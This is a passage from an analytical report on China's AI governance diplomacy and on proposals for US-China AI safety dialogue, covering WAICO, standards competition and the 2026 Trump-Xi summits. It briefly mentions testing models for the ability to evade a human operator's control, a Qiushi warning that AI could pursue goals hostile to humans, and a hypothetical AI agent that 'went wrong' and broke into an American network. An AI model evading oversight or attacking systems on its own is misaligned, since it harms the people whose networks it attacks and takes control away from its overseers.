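Open-source AI got less attention from Xi than Sheehan had expected. Sheehan considers open models China's biggest selling point abroad, but Xi encouraged open source in only one line, which resembled one in the 2023 Initiative. Xi ended with a saying about the wise adapting to change. Sheehan takes this as a hint that current plans could change if the technology does, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded more firmly that Beijing is not ready to give up on open source.

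### The conference as a display

China had already used the World AI Conference for diplomacy two years earlier. Li Qiang gave the opening remarks in July 2024, and Shanghai's Party secretary announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, according to Concordia AI (2024). Cai (2024) explains in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that the declaration extended the principles of Xi's Initiative.

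Sheehan told Colville that the organizers wanted foreigners to come and see that China was back after the pandemic. He said they were trying to show that China was open, responsible with AI and ahead in some areas. He did not think the conference was only a show. In an article the following month, he described it as the largest platform yet for Chinese debate on AI safety. In a report released there, the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab asked governments to pay for tools to assess AI risks and to share them widely as "global public goods". Two years later Xi also spoke of providing "public goods" in AI, but his new pledges were mostly about access and training.

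In his notes on Xi's speech, Sheehan recalls a much clumsier attempt at this kind of diplomacy. In 2014, the organizers of China's first World Internet Conference, in Wuzhen, pushed a declaration under guests' hotel doors in the middle of the night. Anyone who did not object by morning would count as having signed it. The foreign guests protested, and the organizers dropped the plan. The CAC has always led that conference, while the city of Shanghai runs the AI conference and the Foreign Ministry handles its international side. Sheehan thinks domestic rivalry among these bodies affects how different ministries take part.

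### Wong and Fedasiuk's warning

Audrye Wong, a nonresident fellow at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, and Ryan Fedasiuk see more danger in China's diplomacy. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), published two months before WAICO's founding, argues that the country that sets technical standards gives its own companies an advantage. Cheap Chinese models are already spreading, and Chinese standards could become established along with them. Chinese companies would then find it easier to sell abroad, while American ones would face higher costs and political dilemmas. Wong and Fedasiuk think China's diplomacy wins Beijing goodwill even if much of it is for show. They want the United States to take part in international talks on AI rules instead of treating them as a threat to its sovereignty.

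The first step in this argument has some precedent, though the harm to American AI companies is still a prediction. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN facial recognition standards that many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. But the major car-making countries all backed those rules, so Chinese leadership in writing a standard does not necessarily put others at a disadvantage.

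Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Slovak think tank, suggests in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that standards may spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through official documents. WAICO looks to her mostly like a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries. If she is right, American companies would do more to protect their position by offering cheaper models than American diplomats could by attending more meetings.

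Wong and Fedasiuk disagree with Sheehan about what Chinese officials mean by AI safety. They write that China has so far viewed the safety of models "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". Their evidence includes a Chinese safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics". Sheehan accepts this view of the binding rules, but he reads the Third Plenum decision and Framework 2.0 as signs of a separate and growing concern with large-scale dangers. His evidence is stronger on whether that second concern exists, because the benchmark shows only that political control is part of Chinese safety testing.

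They also differ in how confident they are about the results. Wong and Fedasiuk expect substantial harm to American companies if China's approach keeps spreading, while Sheehan calls the success of China's pitch an open question. All three think that China presents itself as the generous alternative to the United States and that its actions may fall short of its words. Otherwise they differ in emphasis, with Wong and Fedasiuk asking what this will cost American companies and Sheehan spending more time on what the words mean in Chinese policy and who will use them.

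### What developing countries want

Policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss Xi's lines about protecting different cultures from AI, but Xi was addressing the countries receiving China's offer, writes Johanna Costigan in the forum of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy where she is an editor. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory and could be shut out of an economy that depends on one. A promise to include them carries weight even if it also serves Chinese political interests.

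Sheehan agrees with much of this. He notes that the fear of AI flattening local cultures "often falls on deaf ears" in Washington, though many small countries see it as a real problem. Costigan focuses more on the demand for China's help and Sheehan more on whether China will provide it, but they don't contradict each other on the facts. Costigan also sees limits to China's offer of help. Taiwan is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and Beijing is unlikely to support that in the name of cultural diversity.

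The United States has made China's case easier to argue. In June 2026 it abruptly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, which disrupted foreign companies and governments that relied on them, according to Capelouto. But a government that worries about depending on Washington may not want to depend on Beijing either. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fiber network with Chinese state loans, yet the head of Tanzania's technology commission is developing a national AI model that local startups can combine with either Chinese or American ones. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on IBM machines.

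Basu expected this kind of selective use. Writing in May 2026, he found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars but had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. The signatures in Shanghai two months later made the second part of that finding outdated. Schaefer notes that China's earlier organizations for governing technology have not had much success, and is waiting for a broader range of countries to join before concluding that WAICO is gaining real traction.

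## Does Sheehan think the US and China can work together on AI safety?

Sheehan thinks the US and China can do some useful work together on AI safety, as long as they don't start by aiming for a treaty. In his view, they can compete for the lead in AI and for the support of developing countries while their experts exchange information that makes both countries' models less dangerous. He described this as a possibility in 2024 and proposed it in 2026.

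### The Cold War precedent

In his August 2024 article, Sheehan called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot". The US and Chinese governments each had good reason to suspect the other's intentions. If very powerful systems were close, each would also face immense pressure to build them first.

Sheehan saw more room for narrow technical work, such as testing models for dangers that cross borders and finding ways to reduce them. He cited a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. The United States did not want to strengthen the Soviet arsenal, but an accident with a Soviet warhead could have harmed Americans too. He concluded that a state would want even its adversary to have certain safety technologies.

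A safeguard against accidental detonation doesn't make a nuclear bomb more destructive, so sharing it gives little away. Safety and usefulness are harder to separate in AI, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both. Sheehan pointed out that AI had no equivalent of the nuclear safeguards, and that sharing one would be extremely difficult even if somebody invented it. The two governments would first have to recognize a common threat, and he thought they were closer to that than they had been a year earlier.

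The first official attempt by the US and China to work together on AI safety, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that little came of it because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Writing the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Singer thought a second attempt had a better chance. By then Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had said that its results were similar to his company's.

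### AI safety in parallel

Trump and Xi's governments agreed to a dialogue on AI after the May summit, and in July Sheehan set out what he thought the dialogue should do. In his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country keeps developing AI but also works to reduce the risks, because it believes its own national security requires this whatever the other country does. The most important decisions are therefore about what Washington and Beijing each require of their own companies.

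One purpose of talks between the two governments would be to improve safety practice on both sides. Officials and experts could warn each other of emerging threats and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. The government dialogue would cover the more sensitive subjects, and Track II dialogues would cover the rest. Each side benefits when the other tests better, because an AI disaster could spread across borders.

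Sheehan thinks each country could learn from the other. Research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, but Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system of mandatory registration and testing, which Sheehan says did not dramatically slow innovation. They have since extended it to companion chatbots and are starting on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He thinks Americans could learn from how the system works, though he does not want the United States to copy it. Much of it conflicts with American values on free speech and state power over companies.

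The other purpose is mutual awareness. If American leaders know nothing about China's safeguards, they will assume that China has given up on safety to win the race, and Chinese leaders will assume the same about the US. Each side then has a reason to cut corners. Better information could weaken that pressure, but only if it is more reassuring than what each side had assumed. American officials would worry more if they learned that Chinese companies did very little testing.

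Sheehan wants the talks to give each government confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks. He does not ask them to trust each other's intentions, which are harder to judge. Detailed questions usually reveal whether an official has worked on a problem or only memorized a slogan. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, such questions would also help show which danger a Chinese official had in mind. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee acting on it. Given the divisions he describes in Beijing's bureaucracy, Americans could also gain confidence in officials who do not make the decisions.

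Sheehan rules out any deal in which China does more work on safety in exchange for looser export controls on chips. Making AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, and he thinks a government that works on it only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, he thinks the Americans should walk away. Singer also rejects trading chips for safety, along with any grand bargain to end the AI competition.

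The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva, so the rule excluding them from the talks removes one of China's reasons to attend. Sheehan's proposal depends on Chinese officials wanting the safety discussion for its own sake.

### "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable"

Sharing safety methods can also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan acknowledges that learning to test for a dangerous ability is sometimes close to learning to create it. He says the exchange should heavily favor techniques that add much more safety than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt. If technical exchanges look too risky, officials could stick to broader approaches to testing.

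The numbers are illustrative and leave out most of what an official would need to know. There is no agreed unit of safety. "25 percent safer" could mean that a model complies with a quarter fewer dangerous requests in a test, or that the chance of a catastrophe falls by a quarter. The first does not imply the second, because a determined attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. Capability is easier to test, but a 2 percent higher score could be trivial or could mean that a model can now finish an attack it used to fail.

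The percentages also do not show what each change is worth to the United States. Suppose a Chinese model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that would cost Americans $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so cutting the chance by a quarter saves $2.5 billion. Sharing the technique makes sense if the extra 2 percent of Chinese capability costs the United States less than that. If the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the saving falls to $25 million, and the same technique may not be worth sharing. Two officials could therefore agree on a technique's effects and still disagree about sharing it, because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

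Singer draws the line by subject. He would let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so its developers can fix the problem. He would not let them share specialist knowledge that could increase the risk, in fields like biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He also wants American officials to consult AI companies about what might leak, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests. Officials could apply a list like this more easily than a ratio, but it probably excludes some of the most useful material, since a good test for biological danger needs specialist biology.

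### How China responded to calls for a slowdown

Sheehan's proposal does not require either country to slow AI development. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but Sheehan and Zhuang found that they prompted no official response.

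Amodei's essay of September 12 combined a plan to pace AI development with a plan to keep China behind. He wrote that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. He therefore wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Editorials in the state newspapers *Global Times* and *China Daily* described this as a scheme to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify export controls, excessive spending and regulations that would shut out smaller American competitors.

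A few days later, Qi (2026) went further in the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, citing Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. The same experts called for more coordination among major economies, so even this article was not against cooperation in general.

Sheehan and Zhuang think the official attacks reveal little about China's view of pacing. They argue that if an essay both proposes a policy and attacks the Communist Party, the Party will always respond to the attack. The official silence over the summer fits this explanation, although the earlier statements may have seemed less important. A better test would be a prominent American proposal for pacing that left out the chip controls.

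Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was fairly factual, tracking what American executives had said and describing the different camps. The doubts they found were much like those of American skeptics. They say that China's technical and policy community is not embracing pacing, but they distinguish its skepticism from rejection, because people who distrust one plan or think it impractical might accept a better one.

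In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The distinction matters here because if China's willingness to slow down depends on the terms, the claim that China won't is wrong and the conclusion does not follow.

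The interest in pacing that some people expressed privately is the most hopeful evidence, but also the hardest to check. Readers cannot judge how many people expressed it or how much influence they have, and those who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation. But people in China have good reason to be more cautious in public, so their public statements may understate their interest.

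Other evidence suggests that China would reject a pause. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to one shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). His comment leaves open how China would respond to a pause it had helped design. Gao Wen's comments are harder to reconcile with Sheehan and Zhuang's view. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold AI back because of "one concern or another". Gao coauthored the 2021 paper on catastrophic risk, so Chinese concern about AI does not necessarily lead to support for slowing it down. "Skepticism" seems too mild a word for the position of advisers like Gao. But he also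 said that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, which is closer to what Sheehan wants from the dialogue.

The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, took the danger more seriously in mid-November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view.

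### The summits of 2026

The dialogue that the governments agreed to in May began in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. The setting was awkward for Sheehan's proposal because officials at trade talks expect to exchange concessions. According to Global Times, the same round covered tariff cuts and plans for councils on trade and investment. China's Commerce Ministry did not say which risks the two sides discussed, so there is no sign that anyone offered safety in return for chips, or that the two sides had the detailed technical exchange Sheehan wanted.

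Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Afterward, both governments used almost the same words to announce the AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese version used "AI".

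An incident channel would serve Sheehan's goal of mutual awareness. If an AI agent running in China broke into an American network, US officials could use it to ask whether someone had ordered the attack or the agent had gone wrong. Both governments would need to know what counts as an incident and when to call. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the thresholds for an alert were still unclear.

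The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Neither side agreed to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American technology policy group, reports that before the talks Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that afterward he still intended to outpace China.

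So far this matches Sheehan's expectation that limited talks are possible and binding agreements are not. His assumption that each government will reduce the risks for its own reasons looks less certain. Ten days before the summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). If the US government requires little of American companies, better testing methods from the dialogue will help only where companies choose to use them.

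Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The more limited Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese account indicates whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

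Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The leaders discussed AI anyway, which supports Sheehan's view that the two governments can talk about safety without a deal on chips. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Too weak, or too helpful to a rival?

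Some critics think this kind of diplomacy falls far short of what the danger requires. In a commentary on the Washington summit, published on the same Carnegie blog as Sheehan's proposal, Jeffrey Prescott warns that people may remember the event as "a fatal blunder" at which leaders chose ceremony over action. Sheehan agrees that his goals are modest. He argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and that starting with unrealistic goals could undermine achievable ones. He also concedes that his approach may not be enough, in which case the two countries would "need to adapt quickly".

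Sheehan does not say what would show that the approach had failed, or what should replace it. This is a serious gap because the two governments took about four months to hold their first dialogue after agreeing to have one. His argument is strong against calls for an immediate treaty but weaker against intermediate steps, such as agreeing in advance which incidents each side must report.

Other critics worry that talks will help China catch up, or give it time to do so, as Drexel suspected in 2023. Sheehan answers that the United States does not have to believe Chinese promises, can limit what it shares and can leave if the Chinese side only wants chips. He adds that the American lead in safety research may not last, so the United States could learn from Chinese breakthroughs. Bessent considers a technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A lead may help the United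 States resist an attack but does not make an accident in a Chinese laboratory less likely.

The worry about helping a rival applies more to some parts of the proposal than to others. American officials give away very little by explaining how they regulate AI or asking how China tests its models. Sharing a safety technique is riskier, and someone would have to judge each technique without a reliable way to measure either the 25 percent or the 2 percent.
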